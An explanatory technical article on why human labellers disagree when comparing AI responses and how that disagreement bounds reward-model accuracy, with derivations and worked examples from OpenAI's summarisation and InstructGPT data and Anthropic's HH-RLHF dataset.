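# Why people disagree when they compare long AI responses, and how accurate a reward model can be

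## How a comparison becomes a label, and what limit disagreement sets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two or more responses to the same request and record which is better. Developers use those records to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then use the scores to train the language model further, or to pick the best of several outputs. The method starts from comparisons because nobody has written a formula for a good answer, and most people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one.

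People who compare AI responses often disagree, especially when the responses are long and fluent. This disagreement limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. The limit can be stated exactly, and it is looser than many researchers have assumed. Reward models are commonly said to match human choices about 60 to 70 percent of the time, and disagreement may not account for the whole shortfall.

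### From two responses to a score

A labeller is a person who compares model responses. In the simplest set-up, the labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Many projects also ask for preference strength, meaning how much better the chosen response is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, describes two common scales. One has 5 points, with a tie in the middle. The other has 8 points and no midpoint, so the labeller has to choose a winner. For training, developers usually discard the strength and keep only which response won.

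Some teams collect many pairs at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked each labeller to rank four to nine responses to one prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and one of nine contains 36.

Comparing two short answers about the capital of France takes seconds. When each answer runs to several paragraphs, the labeller has to read both, work out what the user wanted, check the factual claims, weigh different merits (one answer may be clearer, the other more complete) and give a single verdict. Two careful people can disagree at any of these steps. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to do their best to infer the user's intent and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They also acknowledged that labellers, who had not written most of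 the prompts, might infer an intention the user never had. Labellers were told to put helpfulness first for the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so whether a useful answer with a mistake in it won a comparison could depend on which instructions applied.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

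P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent, and only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

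loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is σ(1), about 73 percent. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chose B. Training on a choice of B pushes the two scores towards each other much harder than training on a choice of A pushes them apart.

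Real score gaps vary widely. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on a public set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic and averaged the models' score gaps for each pair of responses. In one pair, the user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses asked what kind the user had in mind. The average gap was 0.0027, which the formula converts to a probability just over 50 percent. In another pair, the user asked for a singer's home address, and one response refused while the other supplied an address. The average gap was 9.16, which means a 99.99 percent probability that the refusal is preferred.

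If 80 percent of many labellers judging the same pair choose A, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is exactly 0.8, which requires a score gap of log 4, about 1.39. So a reward model with enough data and capacity ends up estimating the share of labellers who prefer each response, and it scores the more popular one higher. On this account, disagreement is concentrated on pairs of similar quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labellers this way, with the chance of a correct label set to σ(βΔr). Here Δr is the true quality gap and β is how careful the labeller is, from pure guessing at β = 0 to perfect accuracy as β grows without limit.

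### Agreement rate, accuracy and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same response. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs, meaning pairs kept out of training, on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the human preferred. Guessing yields 50 percent on either measure, which makes raw percentages look better than they are. Kappa corrects for this. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for two labellers,

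κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each ignored the content but kept their own habits, such as choosing the left-hand response 60 percent of the time. When both choices are equally likely, chance agreement is 50 percent, so raw agreement of 70 percent gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. For such balanced pairs, an agreement rate a gives a kappa of 2a − 1. The same guide calls kappa values above 0.6 acceptable and above 0.8 strong, which correspond to raw agreement above 80 and 90 percent for balanced pairs. Wang and colleagues put typical agreement on preference labels at about 60 to 70 percent, a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4.

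### Deriving the ceiling

If two people agree on 68 percent of pairs, a model can still match either of them more than 68 percent of the time, and a single pair is enough to show why. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), describe the opposite assumption as widespread in language processing.

If a share p of labellers would choose response A, two labellers drawn at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A predictor of one labeller's choice is most accurate if it always picks the more popular response, and it is then right with probability max(p, 1 − p). With p = 0.8, the two labellers agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of the time, while the predictor is right 80 percent of the time. Two labellers disagree when either one alone picks the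 less popular response, but the predictor never picks it, so it is wrong only when the labeller does.

An agreement rate of 68 percent does not always leave room for 80 percent accuracy. Suppose labellers are unanimous on 36 percent of pairs and split evenly on the rest, as if flipping coins. Two labellers then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 36 + 32 = 68 percent of pairs. The best predictor's accuracy is also 68 percent, because it can't predict a coin flip better than chance. This ceiling is twelve points lower than the earlier dataset's, even though the agreement rate is the same.

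For any mixture of pairs, call the average agreement rate a and define the agreement ceiling as the highest accuracy any predictor could reach against these labels. Then

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

To prove this, let m = max(p, 1 − p) be the share of labellers in the majority for each pair, so m is at least one half. The ceiling is the average of m over all pairs, and a is the average of m² + (1 − m)².

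The left-hand inequality holds because 1 − m is never larger than m, so m² + (1 − m)² ≤ m² + m(1 − m) = m on every pair. Averaging over pairs gives a ≤ ceiling.

For the right-hand side, expanding the squares gives m² + (1 − m)² = (1 + (2m − 1)²)/2. So 2a − 1 is the average of (2m − 1)². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so 2a − 1 ≥ (2 × ceiling − 1)². Taking the square root and rearranging gives the upper limit.

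The ceiling is lowest, equal to a, when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and highest when every pair has the same majority share.

| Agreement rate | Kappa, balanced choices | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 0.3 | 65% | 77% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 80% | 89% |

This result goes back to Thomas Cover and Peter Hart in 1967. *On the Cover-Hart Inequality* (Gneiting, 2012) explains it as a game in which Bob predicts a future observation from a single past one, while Alice may use as many past observations as she likes. Alice can at most halve Bob's error rate. Here, Bob's prediction is one labeller's choice, used to predict another's, and Alice is the ideal reward model. If two labellers disagree on 30 percent of pairs, even the best predictor must be wrong on at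 least 15 percent. When there are only two options, a tighter bound raises that minimum to 18 percent. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a paper on website fingerprinting, states this bound in the square-root form derived above, with error rates in place of accuracies.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, checked the same point by simulation. Two artificial labellers applied the same rule with random noise, each labelling half of a 1,000-item training set. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on the pooled labels and compared it with both labellers on 100 new items, repeating this 100 times. The average kappa was 0.16 between the labellers and about 0.35 between the model and the labellers. In this balanced task, those kappas correspond to roughly 58 percent agreement and 67 or 68 percent accuracy. At that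 level of agreement, the inequality limits accuracy to 70 percent, so the model came close to the maximum.

Their second experiment shows why a reward model may not reach the ceiling. The model could still beat the labellers' agreement rate when each labeller had a different threshold, but it fell below that rate once the researchers hid from it a variable that strongly influenced the labellers' choices. A reward model that misses something people respond to, such as a factual error that some labellers catch, can fall well short of the mathematical ceiling.

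### What the derivation assumes

The algebra assumes that the two labellers are drawn at random from one population, which is often untrue in practice. A project may report how often its own researchers agree with hired labellers, who may have different standards. That agreement rate does not limit how accurately a model can predict either group. If 90 percent of the hired labellers prefer A on every pair and the researchers split evenly, the groups agree 50 percent of the time, yet a model can predict the hired labellers' choices with 90 percent accuracy. The agreement rate and the reward model's accuracy also have to be measured on the same kind of pairs, because agreement on a small, clean calibration set is a poor guide to agreement on a test set full of close pairs.

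Judgements also have to be independent. If a second labeller sees the first one's answer and copies it, agreement is 100 percent even when the first chose at random and the true ceiling is 50 percent. Shared written instructions don't cause this problem, because they change what everyone prefers and so change p itself.

The derivation allows two outcomes, but many labelling interfaces also offer a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers with a tie option, and the analysis kept the five who agreed best. In 63 percent of the disagreements between two of these five, one person chose a tie and the other picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they agreed well, with a mean kappa of 0.68. A project that drops ties will therefore report much higher agreement than one that counts them as disagreements, and a project that forces a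 choice will turn some ties into nearly random choices. A reader cannot compare two published agreement rates without knowing how each project handled ties.

The accuracy ceiling also assumes that a predictor can pick the majority choice for each pair separately, whereas a reward model must give each response a single score. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences, so the best set reaches 56 percent accuracy, compared with 67 percent for a predictor that can choose separately for each pair. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, lists such circular preferences among the ways human judgement departs from the theory behind a single reward number. They cannot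 affect measured accuracy when each prompt has only one pair, so they probably explain little of the usual shortfall.

### Majority labels and known labellers

All the figures so far score the predictor against one labeller's choice per pair, so the test itself is noisy. On pairs where labellers split 80–20, a reward model that always predicted the majority choice would still score only 80 percent. Noise in the training labels does less harm, because errors in both directions tend to average out. Flipping 30 percent of the training labels at random turns an 80–20 pair into a 62–38 pair, but most labels still favour the same response. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports a similar experiment, in which flipping labels left reward-model performance largely unaffected up to a point.

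Scoring against a majority label, the response that most of several labellers chose, removes some of the test noise. On a pair with p = 0.8, the majority chooses A about 90 percent of the time with three labellers and about 94 percent with five, so the ceiling rises from 80 percent with one labeller to about 94 percent with five. How much this helps depends again on how disagreement is spread across pairs. In the dataset of unanimous pairs and coin flips, a majority vote on a coin-flip pair is still equally likely to favour either response, so the ceiling stays at 68 percent however many labellers vote.

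Some published accuracies exceed the limit on matching a single person's choice because they are measured against the majority label. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) includes a test in which people and a language model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed on 56 percent of pairs, and the majority included 65 percent of people on average. That 65 percent limits how often a model can match a single person, so the language model could still match the majority label 72 percent of the time.

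Knowing who the labeller is can raise the ceiling further. Suppose half of all labellers always prefer the shorter answer and the other half always prefer the longer. A predictor that doesn't know which group a labeller belongs to can't beat 50 percent accuracy, but one that does know can be right every time. The labels in this example contain no random noise. They look noisy only because the dataset doesn't record the labeller's group. The usual method, as *PEBS* (2026) describes, leaves out this information by pooling everyone's labels and fitting an average rater who may not match any actual labeller.

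*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses built around the stated needs of individual users. The best models reach 70 to 75 percent accuracy without seeing the user's profile, while a predictor that receives the user's own criteria reaches 98 to 99 percent. That near-perfect score is partly built in, because those criteria define the right answer in this benchmark. Ordinary labellers do not provide a written list of what they care about, and they are less consistent. Still, the plateau at 70 to 75 percent looks just like a ceiling caused by noise, yet in this case better information closes most of the remaining gap.

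### Estimating a ceiling from real labels

With many labellers per pair, one could average the majority share directly instead of using the inequality. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) does this for classification in general and proves that the estimate is correct on average if the shares are exact. With only a few labellers, the shares are far from exact and the estimate tends to be too high. If five labellers choose by coin flip, they will split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, and their majority share will average 69 percent, even though the true ceiling is 50 percent.

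This affects the ceiling that *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports for paired preferences in graphic design. Groups of five professional designers compared posters, logos and similar work from four image generators. On average, 74.1 percent of the designers in a group sided with its majority. The paper calls this figure the single-rater ceiling, and a small model trained on the data reached 61.1 percent. The ceiling is fair for a predictor that has seen the five votes and has to match one of those five designers, but it is too high for predicting a sixth designer. If the designers judged independently, a five-vote average of 74.1 percent is consistent with a true ceiling between about 59 and 69 percent, depending on whether disagreement is concentrated in some comparisons, as in the coin-flip dataset, or spread evenly across them. The trained model may therefore have much less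 room to improve than the thirteen-point gap implies.

The agreement rate does not have this bias. Two labels per pair are enough to estimate it correctly on average, whatever the shares are, which is a practical reason to use the inequality when labels are scarce.

Another way around the problem is to leave the person being predicted out of the estimate. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people, in groups of ten, which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. They predicted each person's choices from the majority of the other nine, which gives a low estimate of the ceiling because nine votes sometimes miss the true majority. They also made predictions from the majority of all ten, which gives a high estimate because the person's own vote is counted. The ideal model's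 accuracy lies between the two. On pairs chosen so that language models disagreed, most of the nine models tested scored significantly below even the low estimate, so human inconsistency alone could not explain their shortfall.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applies a similar split to emotion labels, using half of each item's labellers to set the ceiling and the other half to score the model. If a model scores clearly above the ceiling, the paper's rule is to treat the result as a warning of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or a mismatch in how the ceiling and the score were computed, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

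## OpenAI's summary and InstructGPT labels, 2020 to 2022

Comparing two short summaries of the same short text is among the easiest judgements of this kind, because the labeller can read everything in a few minutes and check any factual claim against the text. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected 64,832 such comparisons from trained, closely supervised labellers. Two labellers still disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

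### How OpenAI collected the summary labels

The texts were Reddit posts of at most 512 tokens, or perhaps 400 words (a token is a word or part of one). More than half came from one forum about relationships. The researchers wanted a model that could write the best possible summary in under 48 tokens, or about two sentences. They defined quality as how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary.

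OpenAI's researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. Then they hired a few labellers, talked through the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group. New labellers came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They went through paid training on a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs OpenAI immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed the most obvious reason to rush.

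For each batch of work, labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant, which OpenAI called a "naive interpretation". This step exposed ambiguities, because someone who already knows the story tends to fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing. The labellers then compared the summaries on a 9-point scale, from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Most pairs went to a single labeller, but 10 to 20 percent of each person's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used that pool to measure agreement and to show labellers where they differed from their colleagues, and they dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers could also discuss difficult pairs in a shared chat room.

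This care was a response to an earlier project that had gone wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four summaries, so guessing would produce 25 percent agreement, compared with 50 percent for two options. On Reddit posts, two authors agreed 61 percent of the time and two labellers 46 percent. Corrected for chance, those rates are kappas of 0.48 and 0.28, which correspond to about 74 and 64 percent agreement on a balanced choice between two options. The paper's appendix puts agreement between an author and a labeller at 38 percent, but the main text puts it at 46.

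More seriously, Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. The finished model copied whole sentences from the Reddit posts 71 percent of the time, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96 percent of posts. A copied sentence is usually accurate and copying is easy to spot, so a labeller who mainly checks for copying can work quickly. Two labellers who both check this way will also agree with each other, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee good labels.

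### Agreement between labellers and researchers

For their main measurement, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs of summaries from a single model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained to imitate human-written summaries. Labellers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 percent of the time. The margins are one standard error, so the four-point difference could easily be chance. Both rates exclude pairs on which either person had no preference, which makes them higher.

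Researchers' agreement with each other depended heavily on which summaries they were comparing. It was about 80 percent on the easiest comparisons, where one summary came from the imitation-trained model and the other from the person who wrote the post. It fell to about 65 percent when both summaries came from a single model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, with the randomness of its output turned up, because two summaries from the same model are more often close in quality. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the best labellers on the easiest.

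Researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. That number can't go into the ceiling formula, because people who have discussed a pair no longer judge it independently. It does suggest that the researchers wanted broadly similar things from a summary, because otherwise many disagreements would have remained after discussion. Their initial disagreements probably arose because one person had missed a detail, or because they had no settled rule for some trade-off and adopted one during discussion. Some researchers may have agreed only because they deferred to a colleague. Stiennon and colleagues don't separate these explanations or report the agreement rate for the same pairs before discussion.

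On summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, two labellers agreed with each other only 68.6 percent of the time, well below the 77 percent between labellers and researchers. The algebra behind the agreement ceiling also limits how often two groups can agree. If labellers agree among themselves 68.6 percent of the time and researchers 73 percent, the two groups can agree with each other at most 71 percent of the time on the same pairs. Sampling error may explain part of the gap between 71 and 77 percent, but probably either the researchers labelled a different selection of pairs or the labellers who shared pairs with them were better than average.

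### The wedding-dress pair

One of the posts shows how careful readers can disagree even when they have all the facts. A woman is about to go shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that trying on dresses will make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law, who might be offended. She also describes how hard it is to get her bridal party together.

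Summary A says that she is unsure whether to try on wedding dresses and doubts her bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B says that she thinks she will turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. A covers both of her worries but misstates one, since she never says she is unsure about trying on dresses. B contains nothing false, but it leaves out the bridal party and her mother's absence, which is the reason for her fear. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

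OpenAI's instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of weight, with "essence" first and accuracy third. That order favours A. But OpenAI also warned labellers that there were no hard and fast rules for trading off these qualities, and someone who thinks a summary must never misstate the post has a good case for B. Ziegler and colleagues had run into the same difficulty a year earlier. A labeller may know whether each summary is accurate and covers the main points, but still have no consistent way to choose when every summary fails on something. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. People who disagree about which flaw is worse may still agree that both flaws exist.

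The seven labellers form 21 pairs, of which nine (43 percent) agree. A reward model that scores A higher matches four of the seven labellers, and one that scores B higher matches three. More training can't raise the number of matches above four unless the model's input identifies the labeller. The example is not typical. Stiennon and colleagues picked it from ten comparisons on which labellers had split, because it clearly showed the conflict between accuracy and coverage.

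### What a majority of three shows about the ceiling

Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72 percent of the time. By the formula in the previous section, the agreement ceiling could be anywhere from 72 to 83 percent, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in pairs where labellers split 50-50 or spread evenly across all pairs. Stiennon and colleagues also report a result that helps narrow this range. On pairs with enough labels, using the majority label of three labellers instead of one labeller's choice raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

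The observed 77 percent is close to the roughly 78 percent we would expect from a majority of three if 83 percent of people preferred the same response in every pair and researchers judged just as labellers do. If all the disagreement came from pairs on which people were effectively choosing at random, two extra votes would not help, and the rate would stay at 72 percent.

The calculation can be made exact. For each pair, let d = 2p − 1, where p is the share of people who prefer the first summary. Then

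two people agree with probability (1 + d²)/2,

a majority of three matches a fourth person with probability (1 + (3d² − d⁴)/2)/2.

Setting the averages of these to 0.72 and 0.77 gives an average of 0.44 for d² and 0.24 for d⁴. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of powers, then implies that the average size of d is at least √(0.44³/0.24), or about 0.60. Since the ceiling is (1 + the average size of d)/2, it is at least about 80 percent, and the earlier formula shows that it is at most 83 percent.

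This estimate assumes that researchers can be treated as additional labellers, and the two rates have no reported margins of error. If the majority label's true agreement with researchers was 75 percent, the lower limit would drop to 76 percent. Even so, most disagreement about these summaries does not look random, and a good enough predictor could probably do much better than 72 percent.

OpenAI usually collected one label per pair to get as many labelled pairs as possible. Single labels do less harm in training than in testing.

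### How accurate the reward models were

Stiennon and colleagues trained two main reward models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and compared both with labellers on four sets of summaries. Within each set, the same model wrote both summaries in every pair. The last column of the table applies the ceiling formula to the agreement rate in the second column.

| Source of the summaries | Two labellers | One labeller and the majority of the others | Smaller reward model and a labeller | Larger reward model and a labeller | Highest possible ceiling |
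|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, smaller imitation-trained model | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 74.4 ± 2.0% | 65.8 ± 2.0% | 70.8 ± 1.8% | 80.5% |
| Reddit posts, larger imitation-trained model | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 73.1 ± 2.9% | 67.5 ± 1.1% | 69.7 ± 1.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit posts, larger feedback-trained model | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 66.0 ± 7.6% | 57.4 ± 2.0% | 62.3 ± 2.1% | 72.8% |
| News articles, larger imitation-trained model | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 74.5 ± 6.8% | 64.8 ± 1.4% | 66.5 ± 1.3% | 79.1% |

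In every row, the larger reward model matches a labeller about as often as another labeller does. On the first and third sets it does slightly better, which would be impossible if the agreement rate were a true ceiling, though both differences are within the margin of error. The news result is respectable given that the reward models had learned only from Reddit summaries. (The paper's main text gives the smaller model 62.4 percent on news, not the 64.8 in the full results.)

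However, matching a second labeller is a modest standard. The majority vote of the other labellers is also a predictor, so the ceiling must be at least as high as the majority's success rate. The majority beats the larger reward model in all four rows, by three to eight points. Each gap is smaller than two standard errors, so any one of them could be chance, but all four favour the majority.

Other tests found shortcomings in the reward models that human inconsistency does not explain. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then asked different labellers to choose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. People chose the edited version 84.1 percent of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8 percent of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, people still chose the edited version 76.4 percent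 of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time, because it had learned to favour length more than people do.

The reward models had also not reached the ceiling, because their accuracy was still rising with more data and larger models when the experiments ended. The researchers trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of model size added about 1.8.

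Later replications reached similar accuracy on the same data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters matched 64.8 percent of the labels on the Reddit test set. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), another reproduction, reported accuracy separately for each labelling batch. Its one-billion-parameter model scored 77.1 percent on one batch and 50.8 percent, no better than guessing, on another. OpenAI had taken its summaries from a changing mixture of models without a fixed plan, so some batches probably contained many more close pairs than others.

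In the same reproduction, the largest reward model reached 76.5 percent accuracy on labels marked 9 for confidence but 79.5 percent on labels marked 1. This puzzled the researchers, who took 1 to mean very low confidence. The design of the scale probably explains the result. It ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other, so 1 and 9 would both be highly confident labels, and the least confident ones would be in the middle.

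### Whether to discard weak labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence labels before training generally made the reward model worse, even though those labels were less useful than high-confidence ones. Leaving out the labellers with the lowest agreement rates didn't help either.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) of Google Research varied how much labelers agreed while holding the amount of data fixed. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the pairs in OpenAI's dataset that had more than one label: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one that matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and one random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on the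 set that matched the original spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least accurate.

The two results are consistent. A label on a close pair contains less information than an average label, so 2,000 of them make a poor training set. But these labels still contain some information, so removing them without replacing them lowers accuracy.

Two of the pairs that Gooding and Mansoor reproduce suggest why the high-agreement set didn't perform best. In one, all 22 labellers preferred a clear summary of a woman's relationship with a married man to a version with a confusing sentence about what her friends see when they look at her. They split 11 to 11 on the other pair, in which both summaries describe someone choosing between familiar and new places for a road trip, in slightly different words. The preference recorded for that pair is arbitrary,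 and a reward model can learn very little from it. But a training set of only unanimous pairs would mostly teach the reward model to reject obviously bad writing. The useful pairs are in between, where one summary is better but it takes some thought to see why.

Gooding and Mansoor also argue that the sets taught the reward models different aspects of quality. They compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The model trained on high-agreement pairs matched the experts best on factual consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The model trained on the spread of agreement levels had a correlation of only 0.35 on factual consistency but was best on coherence and relevance. This argument is less convincing, because the model trained on the random sample had a correlation of 0.69 on factual consistency, even though Gooding and Mansoor describe that sample as very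 similar to the set with a spread of agreement. Much of the apparent pattern may therefore be variation between training runs.

### InstructGPT: broader requests, similar agreement

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost anything OpenAI's customers submitted. Ouyang and colleagues report that nearly 46 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, about 12 percent were open questions, and only 4 percent asked for summaries. The labellers marked roughly 8 percent of the training prompts as ambiguous, and they often had no source text to check the answer against.

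The responses were still short by current standards. Labellers also wrote example answers to customers' prompts, and the median length was 39 tokens, or about 30 words.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate requests. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time on the first two tasks, but treated that cutoff as flexible. In the final evaluations, labellers were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, with an exception. They should choose the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. Labellers who accept this rule can still disagree about what counts as "slightly".

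The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the labellers in the summary project. That is surprisingly high for a much broader task. Ranking several outputs at once may be part of the reason, because a ranking of nine includes easy pairs, such as first against last. The models of the time also made many obvious mistakes, such as ignoring the instruction, that were easy to agree on.

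OpenAI hired a second group of labellers who contributed no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time, more often than the labellers who produced the training data. So selecting people for their agreement with researchers can't explain the high rates. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that the second group mostly compared outputs from different models, whose quality varied more, whereas many of the training comparisons were between outputs from similar models.

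To test how well a reward model could predict the choices of people whose labels it wasn't trained on, the researchers divided their training labellers into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4 percent on labellers from the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9 percent on the left-out group, whose members also came from the screened training team, not the second group of new hires. Random slips would be equally unpredictable in both cases, so the drop of nearly three points suggests that some of the disagreement came from stable differences between people, and that the reward models had partly learned the preferences of their training labellers even without information about who had made each choice.

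### What 72.6 percent agreement leaves undecided

A reward model with 72.4 percent accuracy may still have room to improve, even though the agreement rate is 72.6 percent. Under the ceiling formula, that agreement rate is compatible with any accuracy ceiling from 72.6 percent to (1 + √0.452)/2, or about 83.6 percent. If the ceiling is 72.6 percent, the model is practically perfect and only better labels could raise its score. If the ceiling is 83.6 percent, a better model could get about 11 more pairs right in every hundred.

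The summary data support the upper part of that range, if the majority-label calculation is sound, but InstructGPT's comparisons may differ. If a ranking mixes easy pairs with close ones, disagreement is unevenly spread, which lowers the ceiling below its maximum. Ambiguous prompts would have the same effect if they left labellers to guess what the user wanted. The two percentages may also cover different pairs. Labellers could mark outputs as tied, and the researchers dropped ties before training the reward model, so comparing the percentages is fair only if the agreement rate also excluded ties.

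An agreement rate also doesn't show why labellers disagreed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stable preferences that the task measures properly, weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked, and answers from people who had no preference. A 60–40 split could come from any of these. It could also come from a factual error that 60 percent of labellers overlooked, in which case a reward model would get a higher accuracy score by repeating their mistake.

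Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once to save money, and they acknowledged that repeated labels would have helped them find where their contractors disagreed. Four independent labels on a sample of test pairs would also have narrowed the range for the accuracy ceiling, because they show how disagreement is distributed as well as how much there is.

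## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, 2022

Anthropic mostly let its labellers decide for themselves what counted as helpful, whereas OpenAI trained its labellers, gave them written criteria and kept checking how often they agreed with its researchers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes about 162,000 comparisons from people who held open-ended conversations with a chatbot. When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of these comparisons themselves, they agreed with the labellers only about 63 percent of the time, a rate they called poor.

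Anthropic released the data, usually called HH-RLHF, and many other groups adopted it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the data, counts more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it. The audit criticises the data's quality and its unclear idea of harmlessness. Other audits estimate that 25 to 39 percent of the labels are unreliable, but those figures mostly measure how often a model's prediction differs from the label, rather than how often the label is wrong.

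### Labellers who wrote their own questions

A labeller asked a chatbot for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question or editing a document. The chatbot returned two responses, the labeller picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters, and both responses in a pair could come from the same model.

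About 118,000 comparisons came from conversations of this kind. In the other 44,000, labellers tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response. Bai and colleagues had noticed in early trials that people sometimes got confused when they were asked to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful response, and this confusion often led to errors.

Anthropic's labellers were also the users, so they knew what they wanted from a response. OpenAI's labellers often had to guess what a customer wanted, and anyone who checks Anthropic's labels afterwards has to guess too. For example, a researcher reading a request for holiday ideas can't know that the person who typed it hates beaches.

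Anthropic recruited first from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 people produced some 80 percent of the early data. The researchers read their conversations and kept the people who wrote well and varied their topics, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They vetted further recruits from Upwork just as lightly and ended up with a core group of around 30. Anthropic never selected people for agreeing with its researchers or with each other.

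Bai and colleagues tried measuring agreement by having labellers review each other's conversations, but the scores were a bad guide to quality. Choosing between responses got harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so people who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A filter based on agreement would have removed some of the labellers who asked the most demanding questions. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's method, though Bai and colleagues describe their own assumption about good writers as a conjecture.

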